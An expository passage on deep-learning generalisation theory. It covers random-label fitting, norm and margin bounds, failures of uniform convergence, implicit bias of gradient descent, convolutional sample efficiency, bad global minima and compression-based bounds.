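Theorists knew by the 1990s that large networks have a large VC dimension, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces awareness of the puzzle to work by Peter Bartlett in 1996. The new finding was that standard training easily fits random labels. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why this means that effective capacity, the capacity of the set of functions that training can reach, is also large. If that set were simple, training error would stay close to expected error. Expected error is high on random labels, so training error would be high too, but it was almost zero.

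Other kinds of model behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues tried a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. It can fit any labels exactly by solving a system of linear equations, yet its test error on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 was 46%, about half the error of guessing. Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov later reproduced the behaviour with Gaussian processes, a classical statistical method that places probabilities directly on functions.

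The result also doesn't contradict the classical theorems, which give no guarantee for a class this rich. When the data are noisy, even the best predictor is wrong on some fraction q of new examples, so a network with zero training error has a gap of at least q, however much data it receives. This rules out bounds on the gap that shrink to zero as the data grow. Sterkenburg and colleagues, following Mikhail Belkin, conclude that bounds on the gap are vacuous, but that seems too strong, since a bound only slightly above q would still be informative.

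The experiment also left open the possibility that training on natural labels reaches a much smaller set of functions than training on random labels. Later work tried to describe that set by the size of the weights.

### Measuring capacity by weights and margins

In the three-point example, the labels 1, 0 and 1 required output weights of 2, −6 and 10. The labels 1, 3 and 5, which lie on a straight line, would need only 2, 0 and 0. Irregular labels can require larger weights, so the size of the weights might distinguish a network that has memorised noise from one that has learned a pattern. Bartlett gave a bound of this kind in 1998 for networks with smooth, S-shaped activation functions. It assumes a limit on the total size of the weights entering each unit and doesn't depend on the number of units.

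The idea is easiest to see for a linear classifier, which outputs w·x and predicts its sign. Suppose w has length at most r and every input has length at most B. The Rademacher complexity is the average, over random signs σᵢ, of the largest possible value of w·v, where v = (1/m) Σ σᵢxᵢ. That largest value is r times the length of v. Because the random signs make the inputs partly cancel, the average length of v is at most B/√m. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most rB/√m, regardless of how many coordinates the inputs have.

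The sign of w·x doesn't change if one halves all the weights, so their size means little on its own. One therefore compares it with the margin, y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct and large when the input lies well on the right side of the boundary. For any margin γ chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + 2rB/(γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ)/2m)

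for every classifier in the class. If rB/γ is 10 and there are 50,000 examples, the middle term is about 9%. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved the first bound for linear classifiers with the best possible dependence, up to constant factors, on the margin, the fraction of training points that achieve it, the sample size and the failure probability.

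Such bounds are tighter when the weights are confined to a small region chosen in advance, wherever that region lies. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that they are therefore not evidence that functions with small weights are easier to learn. Adding the same fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the random signs cancel the addition on average. A class of weight vectors within distance r of some enormous vector w₀ thus gets the same bound as one within distance r of zero. The bounds do not determine which region suits the data.

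For deep networks, a natural centre for the region is the random starting point of training. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound on the gap that, for L layers of width h, is of order

(B L √h / (γ√m)) · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · √( Σₖ ‖Wₖ − Zₖ‖²_F / ‖Wₖ‖² )

leaving out logarithms. Here Wₖ holds the trained weights of layer k and Zₖ their initial values. The norm ‖Wₖ‖ is the most that layer k can stretch any vector, so the product limits how strongly the whole network can amplify a change in its input. The square root measures how far the weights moved in training, and the subscript F marks the ordinary distance between two lists of weights.

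### How the measures behave in practice

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether such bounds improve with more data. They trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell with the number of examples m as m^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4 and the product of the layer norms grew roughly as m, so the bounds grew as m^0.68. With sixteen times as much data, the test error would fall by about 70% and these bounds would rise more than sixfold, whereas an ordinary VC bound would shrink. The norm-based bounds scaled better with m when each training step used more examples.

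In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than a dozen published bounds empirically. According to *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023), none was tight throughout. A loose bound could still rank networks correctly, but the thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that many of the measures in such bounds correlate negatively with generalisation, so they tend to rank worse networks above better ones. A small example from Zhang and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this. Preprocessing the MNIST digits reduced the test error of their kernel method from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

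More recent tests suggest that some of these measures mostly reflect details of training. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) studied the path norm, which many researchers regard as the best norm-based measure. It combines the products of weights along every path from input to output. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing. Switching from plain gradient descent with momentum to Adam, another common training method, at the same learning rate lowered the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 and changed how it varied with the amount of data. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it back to between 100,000 and a million. The test error barely changed in either case.

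Zhang and Louis also give a reason to expect such failures. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output insensitive to the overall scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis proved that, for these networks, two training schedules can yield the same function at every step while the weights differ in size by orders of magnitude. A measure that depends on the size of the weights then gives different values to identical functions.

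### Uniform convergence on the functions training reaches

Nagarajan and Kolter argued that better measures might not avoid these problems, because the difficulty lies in uniform convergence itself. They considered the smallest class to which it could be applied, the functions that the learner returns on typical samples from the given source. They gave examples in which every function in this class has a tiny expected error but uniform convergence still fails.

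In their simplest example, a few coordinates of each input are the signal, equal to 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The other D coordinates are Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 32/D each, and D is much larger than m, the number of training examples. The learner is a linear classifier that starts at zero and takes one gradient step for each example. Its signal weights become 2mu, and its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

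- On a new example, the signal contributes 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(m/D). If D = 1,024m, that is 1, and the classifier errs about once in 30,000 examples.
- On a training example, the noise vector is itself part of the weights and adds about 32y. The output is about 36y, which is correct by a wide margin.
- If one reverses the noise of a training example and keeps its signal and label, the output is about 4y − 32y = −28y, which is wrong.

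The classifier thus misclassifies the whole reversed training set. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed set is as likely to be drawn from the source as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of samples, say a quarter, but at least half the time neither the training set nor its reversal is excluded. The bound must then cover a function that the learner returns, with an expected error near zero, on a sample where its error is 100%. The best uniform bound for this learner is therefore close to 100%.

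The margin bound is no better here. The weights have a length of about 6√m, the inputs have a length of about 5.7, and the training examples have a margin of about 36, so the middle term, 2rB/(γ√m), is about 190% for every sample size.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified the entire new set, although its test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They conjectured that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple at large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points. The irregularities hardly affect new data, but they prevent uniform convergence from explaining why the network generalises.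 The evidence for the conjecture comes from constructed problems, so it is still unclear how much it explains about networks trained on photographs.

### Replies to the argument

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged a limitation of the argument. Uniform convergence is usually two-sided, meaning that training error may be neither much lower nor much higher than expected error. To trust a low training error, one only needs to know that it is not much lower than the expected error. In the linear example, the bad sample instead gives a good function a high training error. A one-sided version could not fail in this way, because all the functions in question have a small expected error. But one would already have to know this to use the smaller class, and Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no existing technique that was purely one-sided.

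Ebtekar and colleagues have since proved a one-sided failure of uniform convergence, confirming a conjecture from 2020. They study linear regression with some informative coordinates and a very large number of faint, uninformative ones. The exact fit with the smallest weights predicts well. But across all linear predictors whose weights are no larger, the largest amount by which expected error exceeds training error grows without limit as the sample grows. Because these predictors include ones that training would never return, the result counts against norm-based bounds more than against uniform convergence on the learned functions alone.

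Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted that uniform convergence can fail for the learned function ĥ and proposed to apply it to a substitute g. The gap of ĥ splits, on average over samples, into three parts:

R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ) = [R(ĥ) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(ĥ)]

If g comes from a sufficiently simple class, uniform convergence controls the middle part, and other arguments have to control the rest. In linear regression with more coordinates than examples, Negrea and colleagues took g to be the smallest exact fit to the same training data with the noise in the answers removed. Nobody could compute this g in practice, because the noise is unknown, but it serves in a proof. With it they recovered essentially the known conditions under which interpolation does no harm in this problem. (They had first claimed slightly weaker conditions, and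 withdrew the claim after Alexander Tsigler found an error.)

This defence leaves uniform convergence a role, but a smaller one than it had in the classical theory. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, g could be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero, which has few parameters and an excellent bound. But explaining why the noise weights do so little damage on new data requires a separate argument about the learner and the source.

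### Why no such bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues asked whether any bound could be close to the true error for all learners and all sources. Their main result rules this out for every formula that uses only the training set, the learned function and the hypothesis class. The proof uses the same kind of source as the no-free-lunch argument, with d shattered points and n ≤ d/2 training examples. One learner happens to return the correct function, so its error is zero. Another returns a random function that fits the examples. It gets about half of the unseen points wrong, so its error is at least about (d − n)/2d. The same training set and learned function can arise in both cases, so the formula must give the same value. It is therefore wrong by at least about (d − n)/4d in one of them. This is an eighth when n = d/2, and almost a quarter for the eight-layer network with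 a VC dimension of at least 10.8 million and 50,000 examples.

A formula that also takes the learning rule into account can exclude the artificial case of a learner that always happens to return the right function. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that such formulas face a trade-off. In the three-bit example, the rule that prefers functions of few bits makes no errors if the correct function is the first bit. It returns the same function if the correct one is any of the other seven that fit the training examples, and then makes between one and three errors on the missing inputs. The training set and the rule are the same in all eight cases, so no calculation from them can distinguish the cases. In general, if a learner does well on part of a class that is too rich to learn completely, its error can't be predictable on every source. For one family of problems with eleven labels, Gastpar and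 colleagues showed that any estimate of the error can be off by 45 percentage points more than 40% of the time.

Gastpar and colleagues grant that the practical meaning of these theorems is open to debate. A bound can still be tight for a particular learner on a particular kind of data. They recommend that researchers who propose new bounds state which data sources or learners the bounds are meant for.

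Their later paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), makes that recommendation more precise. It shows that a learner has a tight bound if its loss changes little enough when the training data change, and that certain kinds of instability caused by inductive bias rule out such a bound. The result applies to a given collection of sources, whereas uniform stability must hold for every possible training set. A network that is unstable on random labels could therefore still have a tight bound on a collection of sources with natural labels.

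## Equally expressive models that generalise differently

Gastpar and colleagues' proof used two learners that share a hypothesis class but perform very differently on new data. The same happens with models people actually train, and in simple cases one can identify exactly what causes the difference.

### Models with a single parameter

Counting parameters is a poor way to measure expressivity. For example, one model with a single parameter, θ, gives a number x the label 1 if sin(θx) is positive and 0 otherwise. The online demonstration *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* shows this model as a sine wave that passes above some data points and below others. A larger θ makes the wave oscillate faster.

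To shatter m points, place them at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on down to 10⁻ᵐ, and set

θ = π(1 + Σ 10ⁱ)

where the sum runs over the points 10⁻ⁱ that should get the label 0. For three points with labels 0, 1 and 0, this gives θ = π(1 + 10 + 1,000) = 1,011π. Sine repeats every 2π, so at x = 0.1 the model computes sin(101.1π) = sin(1.1π), which is negative. At 0.01 it computes sin(10.11π) = sin(0.11π), which is positive, and at 0.001 it computes sin(1.011π), which is negative again.

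The same recipe works for any labels. At the point 10⁻ʲ, the terms for smaller points add even multiples of π, which don't change the sine. The term for the point itself, if present, adds π and reverses its sign. Everything else adds up to less than π/8, which is too little to change the sign. The VC dimension is therefore infinite.

The recipe depends on where the points are. No θ gives the labels 1, 1, 0 and 1 to the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first three labels require θ to lie between π/3 and π/2, up to full turns, which makes the sine at 4 negative. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019), however, gives a formula that reproduces any list of values between 0 and 1, to any chosen precision, at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Steven Piantadosi had earlier published a similar one-parameter formula.

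The trick is to store the data in the digits of the parameter. Suppose the values are 0.42, 0.17 and 0.93. Written one after another, they give α = 0.421793. Multiplying α by 100 and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.1793, which is close to the second value. Multiplying by 10,000 instead leaves 0.93, the third. Boué does the same with τ binary digits per value and then makes the formula smooth:

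f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

The factor 2^(xτ) shifts the digits, and the sine removes the whole-number part because it is periodic. One has to transform the data before storing them so that the squared sine returns the right values. With eight binary digits per value, the error is always below 0.025. Boué used the formula to draw animals, play a recording of a voice saying "Hello world" and produce small colour pictures like those in CIFAR-10.

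Such a model cannot predict anything new. Boué stored 95 daily values of the S&P 500 in about 230 decimal digits. The formula reproduced those 95 days, but from day 96 onwards its output jumped about at random. The output for day 96 depends on digits beyond the stored ones, which the first 95 values don't constrain. So for any value on day 96, some α predicts it and fits the earlier days equally well.

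A polynomial of degree 94 can also pass through any 95 values. If the index had risen in a straight line, the only such polynomial would be the line itself, and it would continue the trend exactly. Boué's formula would fit the same 95 values to within its precision and then produce noise. Both models can fit any 95 values, but only the polynomial extends this particular regularity. (On real prices it would do badly too, since a curve of degree 94 through noisy points swings wildly beyond them.)

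One parameter can hold any amount of data only because a real number has infinitely many digits. A parameter with b bits has at most 2ᵇ values, so the model can compute at most 2ᵇ functions. Shattering k points takes 2ᵏ functions, so the VC dimension is at most b. Siebes shows this for finite classes in general in *Examples of the VC Dimension*. With a 32-bit parameter and 1,000 labelled examples, the union bound for finite classes limits the gap between training and expected error to about 0.11 at 95% confidence. With 1,000 bits, enough to store one label per example, the limit is 0.59, which still allows a model that memorises the examples and guesses everything else.

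### A polynomial with and without a preference for low powers

Bits are a better measure of a class than parameters, but even a fixed class with a fixed number of bits can generalise well or badly. Wilson's polynomial is a convenient example because the preference is visible in the formula. The model is f(x, w) = Σ wⱼxʲ, and training minimises

L(w) = −log p(y | f(x, w)) + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

The first term measures the fit to the data as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answers. If the noise in the answers is Gaussian with variance σ², this term is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so a small σ forces the polynomial to fit the data almost exactly. The second term is the penalty on high powers.

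Suppose a cubic is fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). An exact fit needs a constant term of zero and three other coefficients that add up to 1. With the same penalty on every coefficient, the exact fit with the smallest penalty sets each of the three to 1/3 and predicts 4.67 at x = 2. If the penalty instead grows by a factor of γ with each power of x, then γ = 10 gives coefficients of about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for x, x² and x³, and a prediction of 2.23. With γ = 100 the prediction is 2.02, close to the straight line's 2. All three fits come from the same class and have zero training error. Wilson describes the model as choosing the line itself when the data lie on one, which is slightly too strong because moving a little weight to higher powers usually reduces a squared penalty.

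In Wilson's tests, the penalised order-15 polynomial was competitive with the order-2 model on small training sets, because high powers seldom improve the fit to a few points enough to offset the penalty on them. On large training sets it was competitive with the unpenalised order-15 model, because the fit to the data then outweighed the penalty.

A soft inductive bias like this one does not change expressivity, because it rules out no functions. Wilson's 150th-order polynomial fitted structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise perfectly, just as Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels.

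The form of the preference matters as much as its presence. In a widely used 2006 textbook, Christopher Bishop concluded that a Bayesian model-selection criterion favours polynomials of intermediate order. Wilson attributes this result to the textbook's prior assumptions, which treated all coefficients alike. In 2000, Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani had found that the same criterion favours high-order models, in their case sums of waves, if higher-order coefficients are expected to be smaller.

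In the forum essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse compares a polynomial with a neural network that has about as many parameters. Fitting a polynomial of degree 500,000 to 50,000 data points leaves about 450,000 degrees of freedom, and one should expect the polynomial to generalise very poorly. But a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, generalises well. Skalse adds that more parameters usually help the network and would probably hurt the polynomial.

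The two accounts are compatible. Skalse's expectation is reasonable for a polynomial fitted without a suitable preference, and Wilson's results show that a suitable preference can remove the problem, although his experiments stop at order 150. Skalse also attributes the network's success to an inductive bias towards functions of low complexity. Wilson had to add the preference to the polynomial by hand, whereas a network trained in the ordinary way seems to have one already. Linear models show one way such a preference can arise, from the arrangement of the weights.

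### Two exact fits to one data point

A linear model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, exactly fits a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and answer 2 whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. Among the weights that satisfy this equation, minimising the ℓ2 norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), gives (0.4, 0.8), while minimising the ℓ1 norm, |w₁| + |w₂|, gives (0, 1). The first solution has an ℓ1 norm of 1.2, and the second has an ℓ1 norm of 1.

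The two solutions agree only on inputs that are multiples of (1, 2). For the input (3, 0), the ℓ2 solution predicts 1.2 and the ℓ1 solution predicts 0. The ℓ1 solution is right everywhere if the correct answer is always x₂, while the ℓ2 solution is right everywhere if it is always 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂. Minimising the ℓ1 norm tends to produce solutions in which many weights are exactly zero, so it suits problems in which only a few inputs matter.

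Ordinary gradient descent started from zero finds the ℓ2 solution without any penalty. For this example, the gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights can only move along the line through zero and (1, 2). That line meets the set of exact fits at (0.4, 0.8).

### The same linear functions written as products

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) studied what changes when they replace each weight wᵢ of a linear model with uᵢ² − vᵢ² and train uᵢ and vᵢ instead. One can think of this as a simple two-layer network without nonlinear activations. Since uᵢ² − vᵢ² can take any value, the new model represents exactly the same functions as the original. The two models differ in their parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights.

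Let all uᵢ and vᵢ start at the same number α, so that the model initially outputs zero, and let gradient descent take very small steps. Write r for the current prediction minus the correct answer. For one training example, uᵢ then changes at the rate −4r·xᵢ·uᵢ and vᵢ at the rate 4r·xᵢ·vᵢ. Each changes in proportion to its own size, which leads to exponential growth or decay. Solving these equations gives

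wᵢ = 2α² sinh(s·xᵢ), where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2

The number s starts at zero and changes until the model fits the example. If α is large, a small s is enough. For small z, sinh(z) is almost equal to z, so the weights wᵢ are nearly proportional to the inputs xᵢ, as in ordinary gradient descent. If α is small, s has to become large, and the exponential gives the weight on the larger input a big lead over the other. In the example with inputs (1, 2) and answer 2, the final weights are:

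| Starting value α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

The result moves from the ℓ2 solution (0.4, 0.8) to the ℓ1 solution (0, 1) as the starting weights shrink. The training example, the functions the model can represent and the update rule are the same in every row.

Woodworth and colleagues proved the general version. If training reaches zero error, it arrives at the exact fit that minimises

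Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

When z is small, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α makes Q behave like a sum of squares. When z is large, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|. For a small α, the logarithm is nearly the same for all weights of ordinary size, so Q behaves like the sum of their absolute values. Researchers call the small-α case the rich regime and the large-α case the kernel regime, because with a large α the model trains like a kernel method with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

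The choice greatly affects how much data the model needs. Suppose the d inputs are independent and Gaussian, and only k of them affect the answer. The ℓ1 solution generalises well with on the order of k·log d examples, whereas the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. If five of 10,000 inputs matter, that is about 46 examples versus 10,000, leaving out constant factors. With a few hundred examples, a model started from large weights could fit its training data perfectly and still predict poorly.

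Small starting weights also make training slow to start, because the gradient shrinks to zero as the weights do. Woodworth and colleagues showed that for some problems, α has to be exponentially small before Q comes close to the ℓ1 norm. With three or more factors in each product instead of two, a moderately small α is enough, which may be one reason why depth helps in such models.

Filling in the missing entries of a table is a related problem. Any d × d table of numbers can be written as a product of two matrices, so a model of this form can put any numbers in the gaps. A table has low rank if its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments, the model recovered low-rank tables from a fraction of their entries, provided the starting weights were small enough. In the kernel regime, the model needs on the order of d² entries, which is essentially the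 whole table.

In the ordinary linear model, gradient descent finds the exact fit whose weights lie closest to the starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues showed that this fails for the product form, except in the limits of very large and very small α, so one can't always work out a model's preference from distances between weights. They also found a similar transition between regimes in tests on deep ReLU networks, although they had no exact formula like Q for those networks.

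### Convolutional and fully connected networks

In practice, a network's architecture usually determines how its weights are arranged. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image, whereas each unit in a fully connected network has a separate weight for every input. A wide enough fully connected network can represent any convolutional one if some of its weights are zero and others are equal, so it is at least as expressive, but it usually does worse on images. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of network fitted the true training labels perfectly, but the convolutional ones did far better on test images.

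Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that the difference can be very large. Their proof uses a symmetry in how fully connected networks train. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, so a matching change to this matrix can cancel any rotation or reflection applied to all the inputs, leaving every output the same. Gaussian starting weights are as likely to take the changed values as the original ones, and gradient steps preserve the match. Training and testing on rotated data therefore gives the same predictions, on average over starting weights, as using the original data. This holds at any depth and width, with or without momentum or an ℓ2 penalty.

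A simple task shows how the symmetry increases the number of training examples a network needs. Each input has d coordinates, one of which is +1 or −1 while the rest are zero. The label is the sign of the nonzero coordinate. After fewer than d/2 training examples, there is at least an even chance that the next example uses a coordinate that no earlier one used. Reversing the sign of that coordinate changes none of the training examples, so by symmetry the network is just as likely to predict a positive label for +1 as for −1. It gets half of these cases wrong on average, so its expected error is at least a quarter. A convolutional network that applies one weight to each coordinate and adds up the results can learn the rule from a single example.

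In Li and colleagues' main result, the inputs have 2d independent Gaussian coordinates, and the label depends on whether the squares of the first d add up to more than the squares of the last d. The input distribution and the training method both treat all directions alike, so the network has to find the right rule among all its rotated versions. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, and determining them well enough for a low error takes on the order of d² bits. Each label supplies at most one bit, so any method with this symmetry needs on the order of d² examples, whereas a suitable convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, d would be 1,536, and the rotation would have about 1.2 million angles.

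Adam and some other common training methods treat each weight separately and lack the full rotational symmetry. Shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way still leaves their predictions unchanged. For these methods, Li and colleagues used a task in which each image is a ring of d pixels, two white and the rest black. The network has to tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Any method with the shuffling symmetry needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its expected error to a quarter. A convolutional network can learn the task perfectly from seven examples with 95% probability, however large the image.

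Li and colleagues also tested a version of the Gaussian task on images with three colour channels, where the label depended on which of two channels had the larger norm. Convolutional networks with ten channels per hidden layer consistently did better than fully connected networks with thousands of units per layer, on both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs.

The networks being compared also differ in expressivity, because the convolutional ones represent far fewer functions. The convolutional network in the main proof can add up squares over exactly the two halves that define the label. This leaves it only a few parameters to learn, and classical theory explains why a few examples are enough. But classical theory alone doesn't explain why the fully connected network needs so many examples. That network can represent the same good functions, and a training method that started it as a copy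 of the convolutional one could find them quickly. The lower bound depends on both the architecture and a training method that treats all directions alike.

A soft inductive bias can provide much of the benefit of convolution without restricting the class of functions. Wilson suggests training a fully connected network with a penalty on weights that a convolutional network would lack, and on differences between weights that it would share. He also cites a more practical method of this kind by Marc Finzi and colleagues. On molecules, whose properties don't change under rotation, its soft preference for rotational symmetry worked as well as building the symmetry into the network. When the data had only an approximate symmetry or none, the soft preference did much better, because training can't undo a hard restriction that is wrong.

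### Good and bad solutions from different starting weights

In the product-form linear model, changing only the starting weights changed how well the model generalised. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced a similar effect in standard image networks. They made several copies of each training image, blacked out random pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it fitted these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for ordinary training on the original images with their true labels. For comparison, they trained the same network on the original images from the usual random starting weights.

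ResNet18 reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from both sets of starting weights, but its test accuracy was 84.8% when it started from random weights and 56.0% when it started from weights that had fitted random labels. Making the bad starting point required the training images but none of their true labels. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with four architectures and four data sets. Test accuracy dropped most, by up to 40%, on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

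A possible explanation is that, from the bad start, training changed the network just enough to correct its answers on the training images and left much of the irregular function in place. Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved relative to the size of the final weights. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, ResNet18's weights moved by 0.95 from a random start but only by 0.21 from the bad one. In a small example with two clusters of points in the plane, a network trained from a bad start separated the clusters with a needlessly convoluted boundary, while training from random weights produced a smooth boundary far from both clusters.

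Common additions to training largely removed the effect. Liu and colleagues tried momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, and data augmentation, which here meant adding randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images. The test accuracies for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training method | From random weights | From weights that fitted random labels |
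|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With ℓ2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With all three additions, the weights moved about sixty times as far from the bad starting point as they did under plain training. Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation both selects among functions that already fit the data and helps training find simple ones, by steering it away from complicated functions before it gets close to a fit. Their experiments used standard learning rates, and they note that plain training might also escape the bad starting point if it took unusually large steps.

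The result is evidence against any claim that gradient descent finds good solutions wherever it starts. It also complicates Skalse's view that the parameter-function map mostly determines a network's inductive bias and that other parts of training matter comparatively little, because test accuracy differed by almost 29 percentage points between two runs with the same map. But Skalse's claim is about ordinary training, and nobody would start from such weights by accident. From random weights, plain stochastic gradient descent reached 84.8% with no penalty, augmentation or momentum, so regularisation can't be the main reason ordinary training avoids the bad solutions.

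## Bounds that depend on the learned function instead of the whole class

A bound for a whole hypothesis class puts the same limit on the generalisation gap of every function in it. Liu and colleagues' two versions of ResNet18 have the same VC dimension, although their test accuracies differed by almost 29 percentage points. A bound can instead set a separate limit for each function, as long as the limits are fixed before anyone sees the data.

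### A separate allowance for each function

Suppose that one can list the functions in a class one after another, even if the list never ends. Before seeing any data, give each function h a weight P(h), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. Statisticians call these weights a prior. For a single fixed function and m examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the expected error exceeds the training error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²). The union bound for finite classes used the same t for every function. Now let each function have its own t, chosen so that its probability of failure is δP(h):

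exp(−2m t(h)²) = δP(h), so t(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The chance that any function exceeds its allowance is at most the sum of all the δP(h), which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class therefore satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. Like the VC bound, it holds for whichever function training returns. If N functions share the weight equally, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln N, and the bound reduces to the one for finite classes.

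The allowance depends on a function's own weight, so adding unlikely functions to the class barely changes the allowance for the others. With a million equally weighted functions and 1,000 examples, the allowance is 0.092 at 95% confidence. If we add infinitely many more functions, enough to fit any labels on any sample, and let them share 1% of the total weight, the allowance for the original functions rises by about 0.00003. Even if the new functions took half the weight, it would rise only to 0.094. The enlarged class has infinite VC dimension, but only a learner that returns one of the new functions gets a poor guarantee, so the prior works like a soft inductive bias.

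The prior weights must not depend on the training data. Otherwise one could give the trained network a weight of 1 and obtain a tiny bound on its gap, even if it had memorised noise. Apart from that, any prior is allowed. Wilson stresses that the prior need not describe the truth or play any part in training, and that a badly chosen one only makes the bound looser.

### Structural risk minimisation

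Vapnik and Chervonenkis had used the same idea in the 1970s, with weights on classes instead of single functions. Their method, structural risk minimisation, starts from a sequence of growing classes, each contained in the next and each with a finite VC dimension dₖ. If one applies the VC bound to the k-th class with a failure probability of δ/2ᵏ, the total is at most δ. Every function in the k-th class then has a gap of at most

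√(8 (dₖ ln(2em/dₖ) + ln(4/δ) + k ln 2) / m)

and the learner returns the function with the lowest sum of training error and allowance.

For example, the k-th class could label numbers by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most k, so its VC dimension is k + 1. The classes together have infinite VC dimension. Yet with 50,000 examples, the allowance for degree 10 is 14.0%, against 13.6% if someone had chosen degree 10 in advance.

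This is the weaker rule that Sterkenburg defends in his sequel. Wilson regards it as one narrow way to express a soft inductive bias. People have typically used it to keep the VC dimension low, whereas he recommends models flexible enough to fit any data exactly, with a preference for simple fits.

### Measuring a network in bits

Applying the countable-hypothesis bound to a neural network requires a prior over networks. A common choice gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions. Suppose a fixed scheme describes each function h by a string of ℓ(h) bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Then P(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)) is a valid prior because these values add up to at most 1. This is because a sequence of fair coin tosses begins with the string for h with probability 2^(−ℓ(h)), and at most one string can match. With this prior, the term ln(1/P(h)) becomes ℓ(h) ln 2.

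Any file can serve as such a string if its length is written in front of it, which adds about 2 log₂ C bits to a file of C bits. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but the size of any file that encodes the function is an upper bound on it, up to a constant for the program that reads the file. Wilson's recipe is to train a network by any method, measure its training error, and put its file size into the bound.

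For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, the allowances at 95% confidence are:

| Description of the network | Size in bytes | Allowance for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per weight | 4,000,000 | 14.9 |
| 1 bit per weight | 125,000 | 2.6 |
| Compressed | 18,000 | 1.0 |
| Compressed | 1,000 | 0.24 |
| Compressed | 177 | 0.10 |

Describing the network by its raw weights gives a vacuous error bound of almost 1,500%. If the same network can be described in 1,000 bytes and makes no training errors, its expected error is at most 24%. The bound guarantees nothing unless the description uses less than about 0.14 bits per weight.

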